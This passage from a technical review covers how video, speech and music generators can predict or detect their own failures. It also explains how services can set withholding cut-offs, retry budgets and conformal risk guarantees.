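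Reliability diagrams group the predictions by confidence and show what share of each group was correct. On recordings from Bridge, a collection made with one type of robot arm, confidence and accuracy roughly agreed. The probe was somewhat underconfident when its confidence was between 30% and 70%, and when the tolerance was very strict. On DROID, a more varied collection from a different arm, the average gap between them was 7 percentage points, and the largest was 17.

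The researchers also recorded 50 runs in a toy kitchen with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The average gap was 10 points and the largest was again 17. Under extreme lighting, the model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and the map marked the recoloured areas as uncertain. This is encouraging, but the robot and the kitchen setup were similar to those in the training data, and the theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only data like that.

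C3 was worse at locating errors. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error size was −0.37 when the tolerance was fixed and −0.17 when the user could choose it. On DROID, it was −0.15. Most parts of the videos had small errors, so a probe could look well calibrated largely by giving most parts high confidence.

Generating several videos and measuring how much they differed did slightly better than C3 in one comparison, with a correlation of 0.42 compared with −0.36 (the signs differ because one measures uncertainty and the other confidence). Variation between outputs also tracked error in *FixAnything* (2026), which uses a video model to clean up views of three-dimensional scenes. Over five runs with different seeds, the quarter of pixels that varied most had roughly 13 times the squared error of the quarter that varied least. Disagreement between seeds may work better in these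 tasks because the real scene largely determines the right answer.

### Warning signs that need no training

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, take three signals from a world model without training a probe. The first checks whether a predicted latent $\hat z$ survives a round trip through the decoder and encoder:

$$u = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

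A familiar scene should come back almost unchanged, while a corrupted one may not. The second signal measures how much the estimate of the next frame changes during the later denoising steps, and the third measures how much that estimate varies between seeds. All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion in the task.

The researchers tested the signals on 9,000 short sequences from 200 simulated tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video, much stronger than C3's figures. But this result pools many tasks, so part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between tasks. The model was also small, with 350 million parameters, and the researchers did not test the signals on real robots.

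The errors were most common in situations with little training data. In one type of error, the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Hansen and Wang used the round-trip signal to choose which new experiences to collect for ten unfamiliar tasks. After training on 50 runs per task collected this way, the model's average planning score was 0.325, compared with 0.228 after the same number of random runs and 0.362 after expert runs. The signal was therefore useful for finding gaps in the training data, even if it doesn't give the probability that a particular prediction is wrong.

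### What these methods need, and the commercial models they leave out

| Method | Extra computing | Training needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-QUBED | 100 videos per prompt | None | Finished videos |
| Demand | A quarter of a generation's network passes | None | Noise predictions |
| Early previews | 0.04 seconds per check, plus any repairs | A small preview network | Unfinished latents |
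| C3 | One extra network | A probe, using real recordings | Internal features |
| Hansen and Wang's signals | From one round trip to several runs | None | Latents and denoising steps |

Only S-QUBED would let a customer test a closed model, and it requires by far the most computation. The developer of a commercial model could use the other methods, but all the tests above used open or research models. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, calls for methods that require less computation and have provable guarantees.

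Commercial models do appear in a related test by Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*. It covers Veo 3.1, Runway Gen-4.5, Seedance 2.0 and three other models, using scenes with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through pegs. For each scene, the researchers generated 32 videos from the same starting image and prompt, changing only the seed. They then measured the distance between the observed shares $\hat p_k$ of each outcome and the true odds $p_k$:

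$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert \hat p_k - p_k \rvert$$

For most combinations of model and scene, the results differed significantly from the true odds, usually because a few outcomes occurred too often. Veo 3.1's dice always landed on the same face, which gives a distance of 0.83 from the true odds. A fair die rolled 32 times would have a distance of about 0.16 by chance.

A method that treats agreement between seeds as confidence would assign near-certain confidence to Veo 3.1's result for a die roll, which nobody could predict from the starting image. However, CaliBench doesn't test whether a model can predict its own failures, and each of those dice videos could be plausible on its own.

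## Can speech and music generators predict their failures?

A video prompt usually has many acceptable results, but a text-to-speech model has to produce the exact words it receives. That makes speech the easier case for failure prediction. A speech recogniser can transcribe the recording, and a simple program can compare the transcript with the text. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

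$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words replaced, left out and added, and $N$ is the number of words in the text. If a recording of a 20-word sentence leaves out four words and repeats one, its word error rate is 25%.

Speech models that generate sound one token at a time also provide signals before the recording is finished. These are the probabilities of the next token and, in some models, attention that shows which part of the text the model has reached.

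### Tracking the place in the text

A speech model's attention links each new sound token to the text, much as an image generator's attention links patches to words. Many attention heads run in parallel, each with its own weights. *Taming Long-Form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, two open families of speech models, a few heads follow the words as they are spoken. In a correct recording, the text position these heads weight most moves steadily from start to end.

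One detector for text-to-speech models looks for skips, which leave out at least ten words in a row, and hallucinations, which are runs of at least 20 wrong or added words. It divides the text into equal parts and counts how many steps the model's attention stays on each. If a part normally takes 40 steps and the attention moves on after three, the detector flags a skip. If the attention stays there for 150, the detector flags a hallucination, because the model is producing sound without advancing through the text. Once the attention has stayed on the last part for the normal number of steps, the detector ends the recording so that the model can't add invented speech after the final word.

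Wang and colleagues report that the detector flags a failure within a few seconds of generated audio, but they don't give an average detection time for either kind of failure. A hallucination probably takes longer to detect, since the detector can't flag it until the delay is clearly abnormal.

The system, LACI, then deletes the audio back to where the failure began and regenerates it with a new seed. A mask forces the attention to move through the text in order until the new audio passes the point where the detector flagged the failure. LACI can repeat this up to a fixed number of times.

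These models can generate speech several times faster than it plays, so they can correct the error before the listener hears it. At four times playback speed, for example, a model has generated 40 seconds of audio after ten seconds, and 30 of them have yet to play. It can delete the last eight seconds and generate them again in two seconds. An error in the opening seconds is harder to correct in time, because little audio is waiting to play at that point.

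### Error rates before and after

Wang and colleagues tested LACI on 144 texts from customer-support calls, with ten seeds for each text. The table gives the average word error rate and the rate for the worst of the ten seeds.

| Model | Words in text | Average, before | Average, with LACI | Worst seed, before | Worst seed, with LACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | Under 500 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
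| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 1,500 or more | 16.6% | 2.9% | 35.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-TTS-1.7B | 1,500 or more | 29.9% | 2.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1,000–1,300 | 5.2% | 3.5% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1,300 or more | 18.1% | 15.9% | 35.0% | 32.3% |

For the two Qwen3-TTS models, applying the mask only when a failure was detected worked better than applying it all the time. With the 0.6B model, a permanent mask lowered the worst-seed error on the longest texts to 11.5%, but raised it from 6.5% to 9.3% on texts of 500 to 1,000 words. The mask evidently disrupts some recordings that would have been fine without it.

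The study gives no rate of missed failures or false alarms. However, 146 of the 1,440 recordings by Qwen3-TTS-0.6B originally contained a skip or hallucination, and LACI reduced the word error rate of every one to a low level. The detector therefore seems to miss few of the large errors it was built to find. Its definitions exclude shorter errors, so it could miss a dropped "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

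On VoxCPM2, a harder case, the permanent mask prevented more failures than LACI did. On texts of 1,000 to 1,300 words, the worst-seed error was 4.3% with the permanent mask and 8.1% with LACI. On the longest texts, LACI reduced the share of recordings with a skip or hallucination from 70% to 57%, while the permanent mask reduced it to 34%. The worst-seed error on those texts stayed above 30% with either method. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's limits rather than to a failure of detection. If they are right, a service could still use the warning to withhold the recording or split the text into shorter pieces. LACI has no such step, and it acts on a signal from the generator's attention without reporting anything to the listener.

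Generated speech can have the right words but the wrong voice. When copying a speaker from a two-minute sample, Qwen3-TTS sometimes switched to a different voice for a few seconds. Wang and colleagues compared voices in eight-second windows because an average over the whole recording would hide these switches. With LACI, the lowest similarity in any window rose from 0.01 to 0.47.

Where a model attends in the text may be a better signal than how sharply it attends, because it can attend sharply to the wrong word. In *AlignDPO* (2026), which trains a speech model to hallucinate less, the hallucination rate did not fall steadily as attention to the text became sharper.

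### A rule based on duration

A much simpler method uses only the length of the finished recording. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, used it to compare hallucination rates in Qwen3-TTS and three other speech models. The rule flags a clip if

$$\frac{d}{n_w} > 1\text{ second} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{d}{d_{\text{ref}}} > 1.5$$

where $d$ is the length of the clip, $n_w$ is the number of words in the text and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of a real recording of the same text. The word test catches clips that stall or loop over a few words. The comparison with a real recording catches clips that run much too long, but a service reading out new text would have no such recording.

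To check the rule, two of the researchers listened to 100 clips that it had flagged and 100 that it had not.

| | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 97 |

These counts give the rule's precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{54}{54+46} = 54\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{54}{54+3} = 94.7\%$$

The rule caught nearly all the hallucinated clips in the audit, but 46% of the clips it flagged had no hallucinations, so a service that discarded every flagged clip would also lose many good ones.

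The recall figure is too optimistic for normal use because the rule had flagged half of the audited clips. It flagged only 4.1% of the clips Qwen3-TTS made in its default voice-cloning mode. That is 41 out of 1,000 clips, and about 22 of them would be hallucinated if the audit's precision holds for this model. If 3% of the other 959 were also hallucinated, the rule would miss about 29 clips, and its recall would be about 43%. Because the audit found only three misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

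The rule also misses most omissions, because skipping a sentence makes a clip too short and neither test flags short clips. It can't detect wrong words of normal length either.

Some of the risk can be detected before generation starts. In its default cloning mode, Qwen3-TTS receives a sample of the speaker's voice and a transcript of that sample. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word of the transcript with an unrelated one, the share of flagged clips rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. It was 65% for three-word transcripts but below 20% for transcripts of more than eight words. A service could therefore ask for a longer sample or check the transcript before generating speech.

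### Entropy and speech errors

The probabilities that a speech model assigns to the next token can also provide a warning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, measured how spread out they are, using entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th possible token at step $t$. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. A recording's score is the average entropy over all its tokens.

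The test used 200 recordings that CosyVoice 2, an open speech model, generated from difficult texts such as tongue twisters and repeated phrases. A speech recogniser transcribed each recording to get its character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts characters instead of words. Recordings with higher entropy tended to have more errors, with a correlation of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.65.

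That correlation is useful, but the test compares different texts. As with the image probes, part of the correlation may come from distinguishing hard texts from easy ones.

How well entropy signals an error also depends on the type of error. In the examples Liu and colleagues examined, entropy was high where the model mispronounced characters or collapsed into incoherent sound. But it was low for some unwanted repetitions, meaning the model was confident while making the mistake. Entropy showed no consistent pattern for misplaced pauses.

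Liu and colleagues also warn that speech recogniser errors make some of the labels wrong. If these errors are random, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one. But the recogniser may also make more errors when speech is slurred or unusual, and if those recordings have high entropy, the measured correlation could be too high. The published figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

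Their main aim was to use entropy in training. They taught CosyVoice 2 to favour token sequences that it already gave a high probability. With plain random sampling, this cut the character error rate on the difficult texts from 13.7% to 6.5%. But when the training was too aggressive, the model started cutting recordings short. The reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so each extra token lowers it, and a recording that stops early can score well while leaving out most of the text.

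### Repeated words and unreliable recognisers

Speech models miscount much as image generators do. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, gave six models sentences such as "The dog was very big", with "very" repeated up to 32 times, and sentences of the same length with varied words. At six or more repetitions, the models said the right number of words in 18.2% of the repetitive sentences and 94.3% of the varied ones.

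This failure is easy to predict from the text alone. If the two kinds of sentence were equally common, a rule that flagged repetition would have an AUROC of about 0.89. A probe on the models' internal states could partly recover the requested number, even when the recording had the wrong one. As with number words in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the models encode information about the request that doesn't fully control the output.

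These recordings are hard to check automatically. Borodin and colleagues joined copies of correct clips so that they knew the exact number of repetitions. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, returned no transcript for 60 of the 108 recordings. For the others, its transcript typically included a quarter of the repetitions. A recogniser without a built-in language model typically got the number exactly right. Whisper generates its transcript token by token, and it assigns long repetitions a low probability because of what it has learned about normal sentences.

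Whisper's own confidence measures wouldn't reliably reveal such mistakes. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on three of these measures to detect Whisper's hallucinations, and it reached an F1 of only 23.6%. A service that checks speech with a recogniser should therefore test the recogniser on the kinds of text it expects to handle.

Other checkers predict how listeners will rate a recording's sound quality. In one part of the competition described in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), eight such predictors rated speech at different sampling rates. All eight had particular trouble with real speech that software had reduced to a lower sampling rate and then restored, so combining them might not have helped much. A score based only on sound also can't show whether a fluent recording has left out a sentence, because checking that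 requires the text.

### Music has no transcript

A prompt for calm piano music has endless valid results, as Huang and colleagues point out, but some defects are easy to define. Under the scoring rules in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), a judge model should give a silent clip zero and penalise stuttering, dropouts and bad cuts. Ordinary programs can detect some defects. In *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026), for example, repeatedly extending a piece with Stable Audio 3 made it louder until up to 10% of the audio samples were distorted. Measuring the volume was enough to fix that, but the project found no automatic way to pick the best takes.

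To predict overall quality, researchers train models on listeners' ratings. The main collection, MusicEval, has 2,748 clips from 31 generators. Five music experts rated each clip for its musical quality and its match to the prompt. *ASTAR-NTU solution to AudioMOS Challenge 2025 Track1* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in the music part of the AudioMOS competition. It reports that a single model trained with this method reached a rank correlation with the experts of 0.99 for quality and 0.95 for prompt match. These figures compare the average scores of whole generators, so they don't measure how well the model identifies individual clips that have failed.

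In *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) report that an open predictor's rank correlation for quality was 0.96 when comparing generators and 0.84 when comparing clips. The second figure may overstate how well the predictor can rank clips from a single generator. The same generators appear in the training and test data, and their quality ranges from near-random noise to professional music, so the predictor can do well partly by recognising which generator made a clip.

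MuQ-Eval's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with expert ratings of prompt match, although it never receives the prompt. The experts probably tended to give better music higher marks for both quality and prompt match. Without the prompt, MuQ-Eval can't detect when a good piece is in the wrong style.

To find out which defects MuQ-Eval detects, Zhu and colleagues damaged 114 highly rated clips. The predictor gave the damaged version a lower score in 99% of cases with heavy noise, but in only 58% with a large change of tempo and 51% with a large change of pitch. Chance would give 50%. A faster piece can still be good music, so the score isn't necessarily wrong about quality. But *Instrumental Text-to-Music Generation with Auxiliary Conditioning Branches* (2026) reports that its generator's three main failures include missing the requested tempo, which a score like this would rarely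 detect.

### Matching sounds to prompts

The standard check on whether a sound matches its prompt is the CLAP score, the audio counterpart of the CLIP score for images. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared it with listeners' ratings of 2,405 sounds and descriptions and found a rank correlation of only 0.28. Retraining CLAP on about 1,900 rated examples raised the correlation to 0.46.

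The results were worse for Tango 2, the newest of the four generators tested, where retraining raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.31. Neither version of the score is likely to be a dependable warning if a thunderstorm prompt produces only rain.

The XACLE Challenge now offers better data for this problem. According to *SPO-CLAPScore* (2026), its training and validation data include three sounds for each prompt, all rated by the same listeners. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether a score picks the best sound for a given prompt, which matters for a service that has to choose among several candidates.

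### What a music model's own signals reveal

In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) looked for signs of quality inside MusicGen, an open model that generates music token by token. They fed it finished clips and recorded its entropy and loss at each token. The loss is $-\log p(x_t)$, where $p(x_t)$ is the probability MusicGen gave to the token that came next, so a less probable token has a higher loss.

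The average loss barely predicted the MusicEval ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.07. A small network trained on how the loss changed over time reached 0.56, and one trained on the entropy curve reached 0.68. The best single source was a set of features extracted from MusicGen's internal state, and a network trained on these reached 0.80. Some of the features correspond to recognisable sounds, such as string music or harsh noise.

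Li and colleagues report even higher correlations on a collection called MusicPref, but each clip in it appears in only one comparison. A clip's rating is therefore mostly the rating of the generator that made it, which a network can predict by recognising the generator.

These results are also not quite evidence that MusicGen can judge its own work, since other models made most of the clips. One of the signals would largely disappear if it did. Clips got higher ratings when their loss exceeded the entropy, meaning that the music was more surprising than MusicGen expected (a correlation of 0.30). But when a model draws each token from its own probabilities, the expected loss is

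$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x_t)] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i = H_t$$

so the difference averages out to about zero, however good or bad the clip is. The internal features don't have this problem and look more promising for self-assessment.

### Before the clip is finished

No published study seems to predict, before generation ends, whether a piece of music or a sound effect will fail. MusicGen's signals at each token depend only on the music so far, so a probe could in principle read them during generation, but Li and colleagues used complete clips. Researchers have begun to study uncertainty in models that take audio as input and answer in text, as in *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), but that task differs from generating audio.

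*SoundWeaver* (2026) comes closest to predicting failure. It speeds up sound generation by starting from existing audio, and a small predictor chooses how many denoising steps to skip for each prompt. The paper says that training an ordinary quality predictor is often impractical because reliable labels are lacking, so its predictor learns from rankings of the results of different choices for the same prompt. It can therefore learn which choice is likely to sound best, but not whether that choice will sound good enough.

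Some failures may be impossible to predict from the prompt. *Muse* (2026), which presents a song generator, reports that some versions occasionally got stuck repeating tokens or collapsed early when they always chose the most likely token. The failures were scattered at random across the test set, although the developers had first suspected difficult prompts. A program that watched for repeated tokens could probably stop a repetitive run within seconds. The retry would have to use random sampling, because always choosing the most likely token would reproduce the same failure.

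## How does a failure score become a rule for withholding output?

A failure score makes no difference to users until a service sets a cut-off and decides what to do with the outputs above it. The simplest rule is selective generation, which delivers only the outputs that score below the cut-off. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of requests for which the service delivers an output, and selective risk is the failure rate among the delivered outputs:

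$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{delivered}), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\text{failed} \mid \text{delivered})$$

A stricter cut-off reduces coverage and, if the score predicts failure, usually reduces risk too. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the risk–coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage, as the usual summary of such rules. The curve is flat when the score doesn't predict failure, because the delivered outputs fail as often as the withheld ones.

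*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured this curve for FLUX.1-dev on 400 difficult prompts. The system generates up to four pictures and delivers the first one that a judge model passes, or nothing if none passes. Another judge, not used in the selection, then gives each delivered picture a loss from 0 (every requirement clearly met) to 1.

| Coverage | Average loss of delivered pictures |
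|---|---|
| 18.5% | 0.03 |
| 25.3% | 0.07 |
| 34.7% | 0.15 |
| 43.8% | 0.30 |
| 55.7% | 0.43 |

Tripling the coverage made the average loss about 13 times as high. The best point on the curve varies by service because it depends on how much harm a bad picture does.

### What to do with a risky output

A service can deliver a risky output anyway, deliver it with a warning, retry, ask the user a question, or decline. If the score is a calibrated probability of failure $p$, the choice between delivering and withholding is simple. Suppose a wrong output costs the user $C$ and getting nothing costs $W$. Delivering costs $pC$ on average, so the service should withhold the output when

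$$p > \frac{W}{C}$$

If a wrong picture is four times as bad as no picture, the system should withhold any picture with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. This cut-off should be much lower for a medicine label than for a party invitation.

The other actions depend on why the output is risky. A service can retry after an unlucky seed, decline an impossible request, ask the user to clarify a vague prompt, or warn users who could easily check the output themselves. A single failure score can't distinguish these cases, so the service also needs some information about the cause.

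### Why warnings become less believable as failures become rarer

In this illustrative example, a service gets 1,000 requests and 200 of the outputs fail. Its detector catches 75% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good outputs, and the service withholds every flagged output. The right-hand column shows the same detector after the generator has improved and only 20 outputs fail.

| | 200 failures | 20 failures |
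|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 150 | 15 |
| Good outputs flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Outputs delivered | 770 | 887 |
| Failures delivered | 50 (6.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Share of flagged outputs that are bad | 65% | 13% |

When 200 of 1,000 outputs are failures, withholding the ones the detector flags cuts the failure rate from 20% to 6.5%, and 77% of outputs are still delivered. When only 20 are failures, the detector flags 113 outputs, 98 of which are good. Withholding them still lowers the failure rate, but the service discards more than six good outputs for every bad one it stops. If it showed warnings instead, about seven in eight would be false alarms, and many users would probably start ignoring them.

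The detector is equally accurate in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of its two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{0.75}{0.10}$$

Before a flag, the odds that an output is a failure are 1 to 4 in the first case and 1 to 49 in the second. A flag multiplies those odds by 7.5, giving about 1.9 to 1 and 0.15 to 1. To make flags in the second case as reliable as in the first, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.8% of good outputs while still catching 75% of failures. A detector therefore needs to improve along with its generator, or the service should use it only for types of request that still fail often.

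### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the service can recognise success, the expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

At a success rate of 80%, this is 1.25 attempts.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate across prompts can badly underestimate the number of attempts needed. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average success rate is 50%, which would give two attempts per request, but the true average is 5.6 attempts. If even a few prompts never succeed, the expected number of attempts is infinite, so a service needs a limit on attempts.

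In practice, failures cluster on particular prompts. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested several generators on GenEval in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*. The best one, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained for this kind of test, was right about 94% of the time. After it failed, a new attempt at the same prompt succeeded only 43% of the time, and switching to the best of the other models succeeded 19% of the time. A failed attempt is therefore evidence that the prompt is hard, and each further failure makes another attempt less worthwhile.

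A fallible detector adds another problem. Xu and colleagues show that if a service keeps retrying one prompt until the detector passes something, the odds that the delivered output is correct approach

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}$$

where $\tau_1$ is the share of correct outputs that the detector passes and $\tau_0$ is the share of failures that it passes. The quality of the detector limits the gain, however many attempts the service can afford. One judge in their tests passed 81% to 93% of correct images and 5% to 15% of wrong ones. With up to five attempts, it raised the accuracy of Z-Image-Turbo, an open generator, from 74.6% to 82.7%, using two pictures per request on average. A more lenient judge, which passed 40% to 70% of wrong images, raised it only to 77.9%.

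Retrying flagged outputs can make the delivered set worse than just withholding them. In the example with 200 failures, suppose the service can make up to four attempts per request. If every request has the same 80% chance of success, retrying raises coverage to almost all 1,000 requests and uses an average of 1.3 attempts per request. Of the delivered outputs, 6.5% fail, the same share as without retries.

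But suppose the 200 failures come from requests that the generator can never fulfil, and the other 800 requests always succeed. The detector passes a failure 25% of the time, and each retry gives it another chance to do so. Within four attempts, it passes a bad output for about 137 of the 200 impossible requests, so 14.6% of delivered outputs are failures. With unlimited retries, it would eventually pass a bad output for all 200, and the failure rate would return to 20%, the same as with no detector.

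Yin and colleagues found this effect in practice when they allowed up to 16 attempts. Individual pictures that passed the cut-off had an average loss of 0.21, but the pictures the system delivered after retries had an average loss of 0.31. Almost all the increase came from hard prompts, where more attempts gave the judge more chances to accept a bad picture.

Rewriting the prompt, which helped on GenOlympiad, may also work better than generating more images from the same prompt. On GenEval 2, whose prompts contain three to ten requirements each, Xu and colleagues gave Z-Image-Turbo five attempts per prompt and let the benchmark's own scorer pick the best, which raised the score from 30.4 to 48.7. GEMS, a system that also plans and rewrites prompts, has a reported score of 63.5 with the same generator and the same maximum number of attempts. The two results come from different papers, so differences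 in settings could explain part of the gap. But a better way of choosing among the five images could not have closed it, because the benchmark's scorer had already picked the highest-scoring ones.

### Setting a limit on delivered failures

So far, the cut-off has been a matter of judgement. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that chooses it from labelled examples so that the average loss on new requests stays below a limit $\alpha$. The method makes no assumption about how good the failure score is, but a poor score will force the service to withhold more.

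Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the cut-off. Give request $i$ a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ of 1 if the service would deliver a failed output at that strictness, and 0 if it would deliver a good output or nothing. A stricter cut-off can only turn a delivered failure into a withheld one, so the loss never rises with $\lambda$. Statisticians call such a loss monotone. With $n$ labelled requests, the rule is to choose the least strict $\lambda$ for which

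$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad \hat R_n(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)$$

Suppose $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. If the service would deliver $k$ failures among the labelled requests, the left-hand side is $(k+1)/1000$, so $k$ can be at most 49. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the service also delivers a failure on the next request.

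The proof compares this cut-off with $\lambda'$, the least strict cut-off at which the average loss over all 1,000 requests, including the next one, is at most 5%. Nobody could compute $\lambda'$ in practice, because the next request has no label yet. If the 1,000 requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next one is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss under $\lambda'$ is therefore their average, which is at most 5%. The real rule assumes that the next request will have the largest possible loss, so its cut-off is at least as strict as $\lambda'$. Because the loss is monotone, the next request's loss under the real rule is no higher than under $\lambda'$, so its expected loss is also at most 5%.

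This guarantee holds on average across possible sets of labelled requests and new requests. With 999 labels and no tied scores, the true rate for a particular cut-off would usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

The limit is also a share of all requests, not of delivered outputs. The service in the illustrative example delivers 50 failures per 1,000 requests, which is exactly 5%, but 6.5% of its delivered outputs fail. It would still meet the limit if it delivered nothing, or if a weaker detector led it to deliver only 100 outputs and half of them were wrong.

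### Limiting the failure rate among delivered outputs

Customers are more likely to care about selective risk, the failure rate among the outputs they receive, but it doesn't always fall as the cut-off becomes stricter. In the earlier AUROC example, the three failed pictures of cups scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two correct ones scored 0.5 and 0.2. Delivering the pictures that score at or below 0.5 gives three, one of them wrong. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 removes a correct picture, which raises the failure rate from a third to a half.

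Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount when the loss isn't monotone. One repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each loss with its highest value at any equally strict or stricter cut-off. This repair doesn't help with selective risk. To keep selective risk below $\alpha$, a service can assign a loss of $1-\alpha$ to each delivered failure, $-\alpha$ to each good delivery and 0 to each withheld output, then require an average loss of zero or less. But a strict enough cut-off withholds every output, so the repair raises the loss for each good delivery from $-\alpha$ to 0. The service could then meet the target only by delivering no failures.

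*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach by splitting the original proof into two steps. Monotone losses keep the chosen cut-off stable when one example is left out, and this stability keeps the risk under control. The risk can therefore still be controlled when the loss isn't monotone, if the cut-off is stable enough.

Yin and colleagues use confidence bounds instead. They fix a list of $m$ possible cut-offs before looking at the labelled data. For each one, they compute an upper bound on the average loss of delivered outputs:

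$$U = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n_d}}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the observed average, $n_d$ is the number of outputs delivered in calibration and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. They then choose the least strict cut-off with $U \le \alpha$. Dividing $\delta$ among the cut-offs accounts for the risk that one looks safe by luck.

This takes a lot of labelled data. With the 201 cut-offs and a $\delta$ of 10%, a limit of 5% would require more than 1,500 delivered outputs in calibration, even if none failed. When each output either passes or fails, an exact bound based on the counts needs only about 150 if none fail. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses a count-based bound for claims that vision-language models make about images.

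The choice of pictures used to set the cut-off matters as much as the formula. Yin and colleagues first used all 16 candidate pictures for each of 400 prompts, as many developers might. With a target loss of 0.30, the retrying system delivered pictures for 57.3% of new prompts, with an average loss of 0.31. When they calibrated on the pictures that the whole system would deliver, it delivered pictures for only 43.8% of prompts, but the average loss fell to 0.16. Part of the difference arises because the 16 pictures from one prompt are not independent examples. Calibrating on one candidate per prompt gave a loss of 0.20.

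Those figures come from a less cautious version that doesn't correct for trying many cut-offs. With the full correction, average coverage was 39.1% and average loss was 0.15. The loss stayed below 0.30 in all 200 random splits of the prompts, though every split reused the same pictures.

A system can keep its average loss under a limit and still deliver many wrong pictures. When people checked the pictures that the less cautious version delivered, 28% had at least one requirement that was unmet or unclear, down from 38% with the cut-off based on all candidates. Many users would consider 28% a high failure rate for a system that declines more than half of its requests.

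### Conf-Gen and sets of several outputs

Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extend conformal risk control to generators. Their framework replaces the loss with an admissibility score $A$, for which higher is better, and chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(\lambda) \ge \frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma$$

The expected admissibility of the next output is then at least $\gamma$. The framework weakens the monotonicity condition by requiring admissibility to rise with strictness only on average, given the chosen cut-offs.

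The system was tested on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had memorised from its training data. For each image, a language model changed the original prompt a little more at each step, and the generator drew a picture from each version. Each picture's score comes from the difference between the generator's own predictions with and without the prompt, and a large difference suggests memorisation. The system delivers the first picture with a good enough score.

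Ten people judged whether each picture was a copy of the training image, and the admissibility score was the share who said it wasn't. The results broadly matched the guarantee, but the test used only 26 images for calibration and 26 for testing. With 26 calibration images, the inequality can't hold for any $\gamma$ above 26/27 (96.3%), so above that level the system has to use its strictest setting. The framework allows that setting to be abstention, which meets the target by definition.

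The monotonicity condition is also an assumption here, since changing a prompt further could occasionally produce a closer copy. The guarantee covers only copying, so a picture unrelated to the original counts as a success. The researchers therefore reported the share of unrelated pictures separately. The test doesn't show whether the same method can limit wrong counts or malformed hands, although the framework could also be used with labels for those errors.

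Another use of conformal methods is to deliver several outputs with a promise that at least one is acceptable. The loss is then monotone, because adding a picture can't remove a correct one from the set. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of pictures needed to include a correct one with probability $1-\alpha$ is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

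A 95% chance of getting at least one correct picture requires generating five pictures when $p$ is 50% and 74 when $p$ is 4%, the rate at which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets large counts exactly right.

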